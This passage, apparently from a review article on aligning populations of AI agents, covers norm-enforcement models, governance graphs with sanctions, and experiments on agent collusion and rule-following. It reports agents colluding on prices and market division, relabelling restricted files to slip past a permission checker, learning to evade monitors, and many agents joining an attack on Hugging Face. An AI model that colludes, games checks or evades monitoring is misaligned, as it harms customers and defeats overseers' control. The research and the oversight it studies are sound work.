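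Chassang judges a population by what it does for people outside it. In his farm economy, a barley farm and a hops farm must both agree to trade before either gets beer. A farm that invests more of its beer acquires more farms, which inherit its rules. Farms that send beer to humans are therefore at a disadvantage when competing to expand.

The mathematical version replaces written constitutions with fixed types of farm:

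- Selfish farms keep all their beer and trade with anyone.
- Altruists send a share $s$ of their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- Altruistic enforcers also send a share $s$, but refuse to trade with farms that don't share.
- Norm enforcers share too, and refuse any farm that is laxer than they are, either about sharing or about whom it refuses.

A farm's fitness is the amount of beer it can expect to invest. For type $x$ in a population where type $x'$ makes up a proportion $\mu(x')$,

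$$f(x,\mu) = (1-s(x))\sum_{x'} \mu(x')\,T(x,x'),$$

where $T(x,x')$ is 1 if both types agree to trade and 0 if either refuses. The proportion of type $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\dot{\mu}(x) = \mu(x)\,\frac{f(x,\mu)-\bar{f}}{\bar{f}},$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness. Types with above-average fitness become more common, and the others become rarer.

Suppose 90% of the farms are altruists that send half their beer to humans, and the rest are selfish. Every trade goes through, so altruists have a fitness of 0.5 and selfish farms have a fitness of 1. If all the farms were replaced at once in proportion to what each type invested, the selfish share would rise from 10% to 18%. The next three replacements would raise it to 31%, 47% and 64%.

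If the 90% are altruistic enforcers instead, their fitness is 0.45, because they trade only with one another. The selfish farms can also trade only with one another, so their fitness is 0.1 and they die out.

### What counts as an aligned population?

Chassang says that a population has *evolutionarily stable alignment* if competition returns it to its original mix after a small number of farms of any other type appear, and if humans receive some beer. Any amount above zero counts, so a population could meet the definition while giving humans very little.

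His first proposition is that altruists and altruistic enforcers don't meet it. Enforcers can keep out selfish farms but not altruists, who share and so give enforcers no reason to refuse them. Altruists do as well as enforcers, and better if there are selfish farms to trade with, so nothing stops them from replacing the enforcers. Selfish farms can then return. Adding a rule against trading with farms that don't enforce only postpones the problem, because a farm can drop the new rule without being punished, and the same is true of the last rule however many are added. But a population of only selfish farms is stable, because a new farm that shares has less to invest, and one that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

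The second proposition is that a population of only norm enforcers does meet the definition. Their rule also applies to farms that drop the rule, so no weaker version can spread. If a new type makes up a proportion $\varepsilon$ of the population, the enforcers have fitness $(1-s)(1-\varepsilon)$, while the newcomers can trade only with one another and have fitness of at most $\varepsilon$. If the enforcers send half their beer to humans ($s = 1/2$), they have the higher fitness as long as newcomers make up less than a third of the population.

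That result assumes a single small invasion. The third proposition covers a finite population in which farms occasionally change type at random, with changes in either direction equally likely. In a population of $N$ farms, the probability that a single selfish farm takes over from enforcers is $(2-s)^{-(N-1)}$, and the probability that a single enforcer takes over from selfish farms is $\left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}$. With ten farms and half the beer going to humans, these probabilities are about 2.6% and 0.005%. A selfish takeover is 512 times as likely as an enforcer takeover, so if changes of type are very rare, the population is aligned only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

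The proposition describes which state the population will mostly be in eventually, but alignment could last for an extremely long time before it collapses. With 100 farms, the chance that one selfish farm takes over is about 4 in a billion billion.

Enforcers are weakest when they are outnumbered, because they give away beer and refuse most of the available partners. Chassang therefore considers *pragmatic norm enforcers*, which behave like selfish farms until they have a large enough majority, and only then share and refuse other types. His fourth proposition is that, with suitable thresholds, every farm in a population of pragmatic and selfish farms is pragmatic at least half the time, as changes of type become very rare. If the full share is half the beer, pragmatic farms must make up at least two-thirds of the population before they start sharing, and humans get nothing until then.

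### What happened in the simulations?

Chassang also ran the economy with 100 farms whose decisions came from OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. There were ten runs of 100 rounds for each starting constitution. The program replaced 40 farms in every round, and each farm had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten. Trading partners could read each other's constitutions.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
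|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than the altruistic enforcers but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades. The pragmatic farms completed about as many trades as the norm enforcers but sent humans about a quarter more beer. The pragmatic farms were less ruthless than the pragmatic type in the theory, because their constitution required them to send 30% to humans even when their partner made no commitment to share, and to relax their trading rules when the average share in the population fell below 40%.

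None of the constitutions prevented decline. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions sent only about 6% of their beer to humans. They kept refusing trades after they had largely stopped sharing, so a habit of excluding others can outlast its purpose.

The simulation used high rates of replacement and rewriting to speed up change, so its 100 rounds don't correspond to any particular length of time in a real economy. It does suggest that the rules agents follow towards one another can affect how much people receive. But all the farms used the same language model, and agents running on different models might interpret the same constitution differently.

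### Why agents need to detect and report bad behaviour

Enforcers can only refuse selfish partners they recognise. In Chassang's model, every farm can see its partner's type. A simple extension, which he doesn't make, is to give each enforcer a probability $q$ of recognising a selfish partner. Suppose nearly all farms are enforcers that send half their beer to humans. A selfish farm completes a proportion $1-q$ of its trades and keeps all the beer, so its fitness is $1-q$. Enforcers have a fitness of 0.5, so selfish farms die out only if $q$ is above 0.5.

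More generally, $q$ must be higher than the share that enforcers give away, so more generous enforcers must be better at spotting farms that aren't generous. The required $q$ rises further if enforcers wrongly refuse honest partners. If each enforcer refuses 10% of them, only 81% of trades between enforcers go through, and $q$ must be above about 0.6.

Reporting can help make up for poor detection. If each enforcer has a 30% chance of recognising a selfish farm, the farm has a 34% chance of getting past three of them. So if the enforcers warn one another, about two-thirds of selfish farms will be known to everyone after three trades. Without warnings, each new partner has to find out for itself. On OpenAI's message board, at least one agent judged the attack on Hugging Face unethical and refused to join, but refusing alone did not stop the other 700.

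Chassang argues for detection and reporting by analogy with insurgencies. Insurgents survive by hiding among civilians, and governments depend on civilians to reveal them. Likewise, no central monitor can watch every interaction in a large population of agents, but the agents around a bad one may notice what it is doing. He wants developers to train agents to recognise bad behaviour, keep the evidence and explain it concisely to humans or other agents. The evidence matters because a selfish agent could also report an honest one to isolate it.

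He also compares safeguards to antibiotics. A dose too weak to kill bacteria favours the ones that resist it, and agents may similarly learn to avoid detection from safeguards that they meet often and can get around. He suggests keeping some capable models out of general use, so that the population can't adapt to the models that monitor it.

### Where the proof depends on the model

The most important assumption is that everyone can see each agent's type. Chassang points out that Anthropic publishes the constitution for its Claude models, but it is harder to check whether an agent applies a constitution to every decision. A selfish agent could copy the enforcers' constitution and still keep its beer. The farms in the model can't do this, because their behaviour follows from the type that everyone sees. Chassang suggests that agents could judge partners by their past choices instead, but he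 leaves this to future work.

Refusing to trade also works only if agents need one another. A farm that could grow both barley and hops would lose nothing if others refused to trade with it. Chassang accepts that his approach can't work if production becomes highly concentrated. In the coffee town, customers' agents could refuse to buy from shops that collude only if they could buy from a shop that doesn't.

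Norm enforcement can also protect a bad norm. Suppose every farm keeps all its beer and refuses to trade with any farm whose rules differ from its own. A few farms that share with humans couldn't get established, for the same reason a few selfish farms can't invade a population of norm enforcers. Enforcement preserves whatever rule the majority already follows, so it matters a lot who writes the first constitution.

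### Does this only move the problem?

Großmann thinks collective alignment is an important extension, but that it only moves the problem to another level. If aligning each model were enough to make its release safe, each model would have to stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned models. If the group needs a separate guarantee, the guarantee for each model hasn't carried over to the group. The group's guarantee can then fail to carry over in the same way when the group deals with people, institutions and other groups. On this view, success at one level never guarantees success at the next, so someone has to establish alignment again at every level.

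The experimental evidence for this is weaker than the counterexamples from game theory, which show that two loyal agents can produce a result that is bad for both their owners. Großmann cites the experiments in which teams gave less ethical advice than single agents and majorities overrode agents' own leanings, but he concedes that these studies define alignment differently and that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

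The best reply is that moving a problem can make it easier to solve. Testing three pricing agents together might reveal that they will collude, which no test of one agent could show. Groups also have remedies that a single agent lacks, such as refusing to trade. A guarantee that covers only one level can still be useful, just as testing a whole car is useful even though engineers also test its brakes separately and governments still set speed limits.

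Großmann would probably accept much of this. He regards alignment as a useful form of risk control and mainly objects to the belief that researchers can solve it once and for all. He proposes instead to keep monitoring how AI affects society, adapt institutions as problems appear and hold people responsible for the agents they deploy. This is close to the continuing process that Carichon and colleagues want, and he cites their call for simulations that test how agents interact. His argument is therefore a good one against certifying a group as permanently safe, but not against trying to improve how groups behave.

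It does show that testing groups could be endless. The agents in the coffee town form about 1.4 million groups of three, too many for anyone to test. Großmann also cites Bajaj and colleagues, who found that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter their joint decisions, even with the same models and prompts. So testing a group once may not be enough to predict how the same group will behave next time.

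### When the members change

Companies release new models, customers switch agents and shops open and close, so a group that someone checks today may have different members next month. A change in size alone could also affect how the group behaves, so a developer who has tested 50 agents can't assume that 500 will behave the same way. Flint, Aiello and colleagues point out in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) that most earlier studies compared a single agent with a group of one fixed size, and they set out to test the full range.

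One response is to treat alignment as a property of the group rather than of its particular members. Chassang's definition already does this, because it depends on whether the population returns to its old behaviour after newcomers arrive. A group's norms can outlive its members, as they do in many human organisations. In Chassang's simulations, random replacement would be expected to leave fewer than one of the original 100 farms after ten rounds, but some of the original rules lasted much longer because new farms inherited them.

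This answers the objection only if newcomers are few enough for the group to absorb. In the model, norm enforcers that send half their beer to humans can withstand newcomers making up 10% of the population, but not newcomers of a single type making up 40%. The limit could be different for other kinds of group, so someone would have to measure it for each kind and test a group again when its share of newcomers approached the limit.

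A newcomer can also improve a group while raising its misalignment score. Suppose a fourth shop opens, and its agent wants to sell coffee at four dollars. Customers would welcome the lower price, but half of the six pairs of sellers now have conflicting goals, so the sellers' misalignment score rises from 0 to 0.5.

### Who decides what the group is for?

The standards give different verdicts on the same behaviour. Suppose the three original shops hold the price at five dollars indefinitely.

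| Standard | Are the agents aligned? |
|---|---|
| Few conflicting goals, counting only sellers | Yes, perfectly |
| Few conflicting goals, counting all 203 agents | Almost perfectly |
| The group follows its natural behaviour | Yes, if the sellers would reach five dollars from an even split |
| The population is stable and people outside it receive something | Yes, if price-cutters can't get established, because customers still get some coffee |
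| Agents coordinate without overriding users' preferences or harming human well-being | Probably not, because customers pay more than they would under competition |

We can't determine by measurement which of these standards is right. Someone has to decide whose interests count and how much, which brings back the difficulty of combining people's preferences. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting values from the top down. Universal values limit national and industry values, which limit those of each organisation. In the coffee town, a ban on fraud would come first, then competition law, then each shop's own policies. This makes it clear which rule takes priority when two conflict, but the paper takes the viewpoint of developers and regulators and leaves out the values of individuals, such as the 200 customers.

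The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose another answer, which is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. That is true, though people who disagree about a decision can often agree on how to make it. The objection also applies to a single agent, since someone has to say what that agent is for. The question is harder for a group because more people have a claim to answer it.

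Großmann also insists that people should choose the target before they see the results. Otherwise they can call any bad outcome misalignment, and the claim that a group is aligned becomes impossible to test. The town could follow this advice without agreeing on everything its agents should do. It could decide in advance that sellers must not coordinate their prices, and let each shop and customer pursue their own aims within that limit. But the limit would cost the three owners money, so they have little reason to accept it. The customers' agents can't impose it by refusing to trade unless the customers are willing to go without coffee.

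## Can institutions keep a changing population aligned?

The owners have little reason to accept a limit on pricing, but the town council could impose one. It could ban shops from coordinating prices, appoint an inspector to watch for signs of coordination, and fine any owner whose agent breaks the ban. The ban would still hold if Ana's agent rewrote its notes, Ben switched to another model or a fourth shop opened. This is the idea behind *institutional alignment*, which means steering agents through roles, rules, monitoring and sanctions that apply to whoever fills the roles.

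### Roles that outlast whoever fills them

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, compare RLHF to a parent correcting a child and argue that a relation between two parties can't scale to billions of agents. They point out that human societies don't rely on every individual being virtuous. A courtroom works whoever the judge, attorneys and jurors are, because everyone knows what each role involves. They want similar institutions for AI, with both people and agents in the roles, and want developers to put as much effort into building institutions as into building agents.

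Their essay doesn't test this idea. The claim about scaling is more convincing for agents that have learned separately than for identical copies of one model, because a developer can correct the copies all at once. The courtroom example also leaves out that a trial with a corrupt judge can go ahead without being fair.

Evans and colleagues cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom for the term "institutional alignment". Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* examined how communities share fisheries, pastures and irrigation water without exhausting them. In Alanya, a Turkish fishing town, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was, so monitoring took almost no effort. Ana's and Ben's agents could share the roaster's delivery slots similarly.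 Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, monitoring, mild penalties for first offences and easy ways to settle disputes. But the communities she studied were mostly stable, and their members expected to live near one another for years.

In 2018, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield gave another reason to involve institutions. They compared an AI system's objective to a contract, which can never cover every situation. An employee hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because social norms and the law fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. They concluded that AI systems also need outside norms to fill the gaps in their objectives. A population that keeps learning will keep finding new gaps, because its members do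 things that the rules' writers didn't anticipate.

### How a governance graph works

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an institution that a computer can run, called a governance graph. The graph is a public map of the statuses an agent can have and the moves between them. In one version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended.

Suppose the council uses this graph for the coffee shops. Every pricing agent starts as active. Penalties rise one step at a time, from a warning to a fine to a suspension, so the council can't suspend an agent for a first offence. The graph also includes a way back from each penalty, because an agent that stays fined whatever it does has no reason to stop colluding.

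A program called the Oracle reads public records of prices and sales, but not the agents' private reasoning, and opens a case when the figures cross a set threshold. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows the proposed move, applies the sanction and adds an entry to a permanent log. A fine takes part of the shop's profits, and a suspension stops the agent from trading for a while. The council publishes all the standings, triggers and penalties in advance in a document called the manifest.

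Each rule in the manifest states who must do what, under which conditions, and what will happen if they don't (the "or else"). The format comes from work by Ostrom and Sue Crawford, another political scientist. Pierucci and colleagues point out that an instruction in an agent's prompt usually lacks the "or else". The agent then obeys only if its training or goals incline it to, and it may ignore the instruction when doing so would benefit it.

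### When does a penalty make obedience pay?

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), who tested the graph in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, give a condition under which penalties deter:

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi.$$

Here $\Delta\pi$ is what an agent gains by breaking the rule, $p$ is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and $S$ is the size of the sanction.

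In the dilemma over delivery slots, Ana gets 5 if her agent floods the roaster's website while Ben's waits, and 3 if both wait. Flooding therefore gains her 2. To offset that gain, the penalty must be at least 4 if the roaster detects half of all floods, and at least 10 if it detects one in five.

Suppose the roaster detects half of all floods and charges 6 for each one detected, so the expected penalty is 3. If Ben's agent waits, flooding is now worth $5 - 3 = 2$ to Ana, compared with 3 for waiting. If Ben's agent floods, flooding is worth $1 - 3 = -2$, compared with 0 for waiting. Ana's agent will wait in both cases, even if it gives no weight to Ben's interests.

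A smaller penalty may only change who loses. With an expected penalty of 1.5, flooding is worth 3.5 if the other agent waits, which is still more than the 3 from waiting. But if the other agent floods, flooding is worth −0.5, so it is better to wait and get 0. One agent will therefore flood the site while the other waits.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because an agent that may be penalised anyway has less to gain by obeying. If the roaster also penalises 10% of agents that wait, the deterrent depends on the difference between 50% and 10%, and the minimum penalty rises from 4 to 5. The agents can also learn to avoid detection. If they cut the roaster's detection rate from 50% to 20%, a penalty of 5 will no longer be enough.

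### Two firms under three kinds of rule

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm, and both firms could make the same two products. The firms could collude without talking by dividing the market, so that each made mostly one product and left the other to its rival. In the pricing games, agents instead colluded by keeping prices high. The agents in the Cournot market saw the results of up to 30 recent rounds and kept written plans and lessons, but their weights didn't change.

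The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six set-ups. Three paired two copies of one model, and three paired different models. Each set-up ran 15 times under each of three regimes, giving 90 runs per regime. Under the first regime, the agents only had to maximise profit. Under the second, their prompts also included a written ban on collusion and market division. Under the third, the governance graph was active. Its fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profits, with suspension as the last resort.

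The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised and dominated products than they would under competition.

| | No governance | Written ban | Active enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
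| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the score by about 1.3 standard deviations compared with no governance, and by about 1.2 compared with the written ban. Both effects are large, and enforcement helped in all six set-ups. The ban had mixed effects. It reduced the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

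The threat of penalties wasn't enough by itself. At least one firm faced enforcement in 81 of the 90 runs, and the Controller issued 427 fines, or nearly five per run. It suspended firms only 12 times.

The main weakness is that the Oracle looked for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score collusion. The notices told firms to diversify, and a firm that did so would lower its score whether or not prices fell, so it isn't clear how much customers gained. Profits were 16% lower than without governance, which suggests more competition, but some of that drop may be the fines themselves. The researchers also tried several versions of the penalties and dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, while the written ban was a single fixed text. Only the governed firms received updates on their standing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines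 from that of the notices.

The experiment also had only two firms, and neither left the market or changed its model during a run. It shows that enforcement can restrain agents that learn from their notes, but it doesn't show that an institution would keep working if its members changed.

### When a written rule was enough

Written rules sometimes work. The preprint *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a task in which an agent working for one organisation held a restricted file. The agent could pass the file to a specialist in its own organisation or, usually for a larger payoff, to a better specialist outside it. The rules allowed an outside transfer only with approval or after an authorised procedure for removing sensitive content. Abdullah X tested four models, with 384 episodes for each version of the rules.

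With no rule in their instructions, agents made a forbidden transfer in 46 episodes. A short written rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to zero. A program that checked the file's current label before each transfer let 22 forbidden transfers through, because some agents changed the label first. Another program checked the file's original permissions instead and let none through.

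How much agents lose by obeying may explain much of the difference from the Cournot market. An agent that asked for approval could still earn 9, compared with 10 for a forbidden transfer, whereas the firms had to give up profits they had been instructed to maximise. The file experiment also shows this effect directly. When agents had no rule and the payoff from the internal specialist fell from 10 to 2, forbidden transfers rose from zero to 21% of episodes. But only one agent made decisions in each episode, so the result doesn't show that a detailed rule would stop two agents from colluding.

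### Törnberg's seven principles

A good institution needs more than penalties. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws seven principles from research on human institutions and illustrates them with science done by AI agents.

| Principle | How a journal for AI researchers could apply it |
|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they share | Agents must review papers to earn the right to publish |
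| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their authority only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
| Different jobs stay separate | One process judges whether a paper is sound, and another decides how much attention it deserves |
| Judgements are diverse and independent | Reviewers use different models and work for different operators |
| Criticism leads to correction | Agents earn rewards for replicating or challenging published work |
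| Humans set the direction | People choose the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| The institution learns | People compare rules in experiments and revise them |

The first principle deals with free-riding. AI agents can write papers much faster than anyone can check them, and they have no professional duty to review other people's work. Törnberg suggests that operators, the people or companies who run the agents, should earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator that submits 1,000 papers must supply 3,000 reviews, so the number of reviews grows with the number of papers. But agents might write careless reviews or trade favourable ones, so Törnberg also wants reviewers to assess one another's reviews. This adds work, and new operators may find it hard to earn their first credits.

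The fourth principle concerns shared mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance is 20%, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each judgement before the reviewers see one another's. This also keeps reviewers from following the majority, as agents often did in the opinion experiments. Models with different brand names may still share blind spots, though, if pre-trained models are as similar as Sutskever thinks.

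### The same agents under different rules

Törnberg proposes testing whether rules that work for people also work for AI agents, by giving matched populations the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. One population might have to review papers in order to publish, for example, while another reviews voluntarily. Researchers could plant known errors in papers and count how many each population finds. They would separately measure whether the agents kept to their authorised goals, because an institution could make agents more productive but less accountable.

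Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that applies five of the seven principles, but he has not yet reported results from it or from the rest of his programme. The closest evidence is *Institutional Red-Teaming* by Chen (2026), which compares the same agents under different rules in a much simpler setting.

In Chen's game, three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to put enough into a common fund. If they fall short in one round, a rule determines who is eliminated before the next. If they are still short at the end, everyone left is eliminated. Chen tested five rules and seven models in 228 situations, with 33,924 games in total. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

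| Who goes after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| A random agent | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| The agent that loses a vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Changing only the elimination rule shifted the share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. Eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any situation. Under this rule, if the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10, the two richer agents can cover the full amount, but they can also hold back in the first round and let the poorest be eliminated.

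These results weaken a claim by Pierucci and colleagues that checking an institution takes much less work than checking its members. In the coffee town, checking all 203 agents and every pair of them would take 20,706 checks. Pierucci and colleagues would check the graph once and then only keep track of each agent's standing. But checking the graph includes making sure that penalties exceed the gain from breaking the rules, and that gain can change when a new shop opens or an agent learns a better way to collude. In Chen's game, the same rule also had very different effects on different models.

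Chen therefore recommends repeating the safety checks whenever the model, resources, prompt or rule changes. This would be a lot of work in a town where agents learn every week. Some institutions may need less rechecking than others, since the governance graph reduced collusion in all six Cournot set-ups. Researchers could test this by replacing some agents halfway through a run and seeing whether behaviour returned to its earlier level. Neither Chen nor Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did this.

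### Punishing an agent that can be replaced

An agent with a bad record may be able to start again under a new name. If the fine is 10 but a new account costs 1, the agent loses at most 1 by breaking the rule. Suspending one copy also does little if its owner can start another copy with the same notes. The fishers Ostrom studied couldn't escape a bad record so easily, because their neighbours knew who they were.

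Törnberg proposes holding the operators responsible. In the coffee town, the council would fine Ana, and she could then retrain, restrict or replace her agent. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes recording each agent's model, operator and skills when it enters a shared space, so that others can trace its conduct to someone. Agents would also take a behaviour test on entry, followed by continuous monitoring because they might learn to pass the test without behaving well afterwards.

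Fining the operator works only if the operator can pay and the agent gives weight to the operator's losses. Agents with little time left, like those that recruiters sought out during the Hugging Face incident, are especially hard to deter because they have no future standing to protect. People often follow rules out of guilt or pride as well as fear of punishment. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents have any reliable equivalent of guilt or pride, so their institution relies entirely on formal penalties, which makes it more important that those penalties reach someone who cares about them.

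### Loopholes and the enforcers who have to close them

Capable agents may follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. In the 96 file episodes where relabelling could get past the first checking program, agents used this loophole 22 times. DeepSeek V3.2 used it in 18 of its 24 episodes, although nobody had told it to look for loopholes.

Hiding a rule may only delay the problem. In Chen's game, when GPT-5.1's instructions included the rule that the poorest agent would be removed, the poorest was removed in 81% of one-round games. When the instructions omitted the rule, the figure fell to 22%, though the rule still applied. It rose to 65% in three-round games, because the agents worked out the rule from who had been removed.

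People can close loopholes as they find them. For example, checking the file's original permissions stopped every forbidden transfer that relabelling had made possible. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument about contracts implies that there will always be gaps nobody has noticed yet, so someone has to judge new cases as they arise. If an AI agent does the judging, other agents may be able to influence it, and its own standards may drift as it learns.

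The Oracle in the Cournot experiment avoided this danger because it was an ordinary program with fixed formulas, so no firm could persuade it to overlook a violation. But it would also have missed any form of collusion that its formulas didn't cover. A language model could interpret the purpose of a rule, but it might be easier to persuade, like the one that METR's investigators used to read the Hugging Face records.

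Evans and colleagues want enforcers to check one another. A labour department's AI could examine whether a company's hiring system disadvantages certain groups, and a court's AI could examine whether risk assessments by another branch of government meet constitutional standards. Törnberg adds that AI editors should record the reasons for their decisions and that authors should be able to appeal to someone independent. He also warns that judging editors by their performance could reward conformity and concentrate power among those who already have it. Checks and appeals offer little protection if every auditor runs on the same model, because they may all accept the same bad argument.

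### Who writes the rules?

An institution can also enforce the wrong goal. Pierucci and colleagues want penalties to steer agents towards the "social optimum", which they define as the outcome with the highest total payoff for the players. If two coffee shops are the only players, the social optimum is for both to keep prices high, so the institution would punish a shop for cutting its prices. The institution would protect customers only if its designer counted them as players.

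Törnberg accepts that experiments can show whether agents follow the goals people set, but not whether those goals are legitimate. He says that humans must keep authority over goals and acceptable risks, and that this authority must be accountable to the people affected. This describes what a legitimate institution needs, but not how to create one.

In many cases, though, an institution can rely on existing authority. Competition law bans price-fixing in many countries, so the council wouldn't have to settle every disagreement between shops and customers before acting. Such authority is harder to find when agents trade across borders or on a private platform. A platform that earns a commission on every sale may prefer high prices and write its rules to favor them. A public manifest would let customers see those rules but wouldn't give them the power to change them.

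### Do institutions replace aligned agents?

Pierucci and colleagues describe their institution as a complement to RLHF, but they also argue that it can work whatever an agent's goals are. Even an agent that wanted to deceive people would behave if it gained nothing by it. The file experiment gives this view some support. The program that checked original permissions blocked forbidden attempts in 51 episodes, and in 44 of them the agent then finished the task properly. The program left the agents no way to send the file without permission, so they didn't have to want to obey.

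Penalties are less reliable than blocking because they work only on agents that respond sensibly to losses. Agents that already lose money by mistake, as the GPT sellers did in Lee's pricing experiment, may not. Strong or severe collusion remained in 24% of the Cournot runs despite the fines. Penalties also tend to come after the harm. That may be tolerable for coffee prices, since a court could order refunds, but a refund would not undo an attack on a hospital's computers.

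Institutions also need some members that behave well without the threat of a penalty. Otherwise every enforcer would need another enforcer to keep it honest, and the chain would never end. Relying on a few trusted members is still better than having to trust everyone equally, because the council could examine a few inspectors much more thoroughly than 203 trading agents. But a corrupt inspector could do far more damage than a corrupt shop.

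Good agents and good enforcement can also make up for each other's failures. Abdullah X didn't test the detailed written rule together with the program that checked original permissions. With the program alone, agents tried to break the rule in 13% of episodes, so if the program had missed one attempt in ten, about five of the 384 files would have ended up where they shouldn't have. With the written rule alone, agents made no forbidden attempts, so adding it to the faulty program might have prevented those five errors.

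## Can competition among different agents protect the people who use them?

Differences between agents have mostly been a problem so far, because they make agents harder to correct and reconcile. But they can also benefit customers. Someone who doesn't trust an adviser that favours Ana's shop can turn to one that favours Ben's. Collina, Goel and colleagues proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026) that, under certain conditions, competition between biased agents serves a user almost as well as a single agent whose goals match hers exactly.

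### Two biased advisers

Suppose Maya, one of the town's customers, is choosing between a bag of Ana's coffee and a bag of Ben's. Each is equally likely to be the better one this month. Maya can't tell which is better, but two AI advisers can. She gets 6 from the better bag and 4 from the worse one. One adviser gets whatever Maya gets, plus 3 if she buys from Ana and minus 3 if she buys from Ben. The other has the opposite bias.

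| | Maya | Adviser that favours Ana | Adviser that favours Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's is better, Maya buys Ana's | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Ana's is better, Maya buys Ben's | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Ben's is better, Maya buys Ana's | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Ben's is better, Maya buys Ben's | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Each adviser always prefers a sale for its own side, so neither is aligned with Maya. If she could use only the first adviser, it would recommend Ana's coffee every month. Maya would get 5 on average, that adviser would get 8, and its rival would get 2.

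Suppose Maya can compare the advisers' records and use whichever serves her better. The adviser that favours Ben can win her over by always telling the truth. Maya then gets 6, and the adviser also averages 6, with 3 in some months and 9 in others, which is much better for it than 2. The same reasoning applies whatever the advisers are doing, because their average payoff equals Maya's in every row of the table. If she averages less than 6, at least one adviser does too and would gain by switching to the truth, so the market can settle only when Maya gets 6.

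The biases don't have to be equal. If the adviser that favours Ben had a bias of only 1, giving its payoffs three times the weight of the other's would still cancel the biases out. But the biases must point in opposite directions. If both advisers favoured Ana, each would get 8 when Maya bought Ana's coffee every month and 6 when she heard the truth, so neither would switch.

### What the theory requires and guarantees

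In general, let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility from action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be agent $i$'s utility, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents satisfy *market alignment* if there are weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant $c$ such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

for every action and every set of facts. Nobody needs to know the weights. They only have to exist. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour one drug company's products. Every drug has a single manufacturer, so if all the companies take part, their biases cancel and the average adviser wants what the doctor wants.

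The main guarantee is that in every Nash equilibrium the user gets at least $U^* - 2\varepsilon$, where $U^*$ is what she would get from one perfectly aligned agent. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, she loses at most 0.1. The guarantee holds without further conditions if she tests every agent in advance and then uses only the one that does best for her on average, as Maya did. If she consults all the agents and combines their answers, it holds when a single aligned agent could have taught her the best action.

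Collina and colleagues also considered a less calculating user, who honestly reports her beliefs during the conversation and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. She does nearly as well as possible if her own information helps her less once she knows what the agents know, and the conversation is long enough. With two actions and a 1% chance of failure, their very loose bound requires about 600 trillion rounds to guarantee that her estimates are within 0.1 of the right values. A real conversation may need far fewer.

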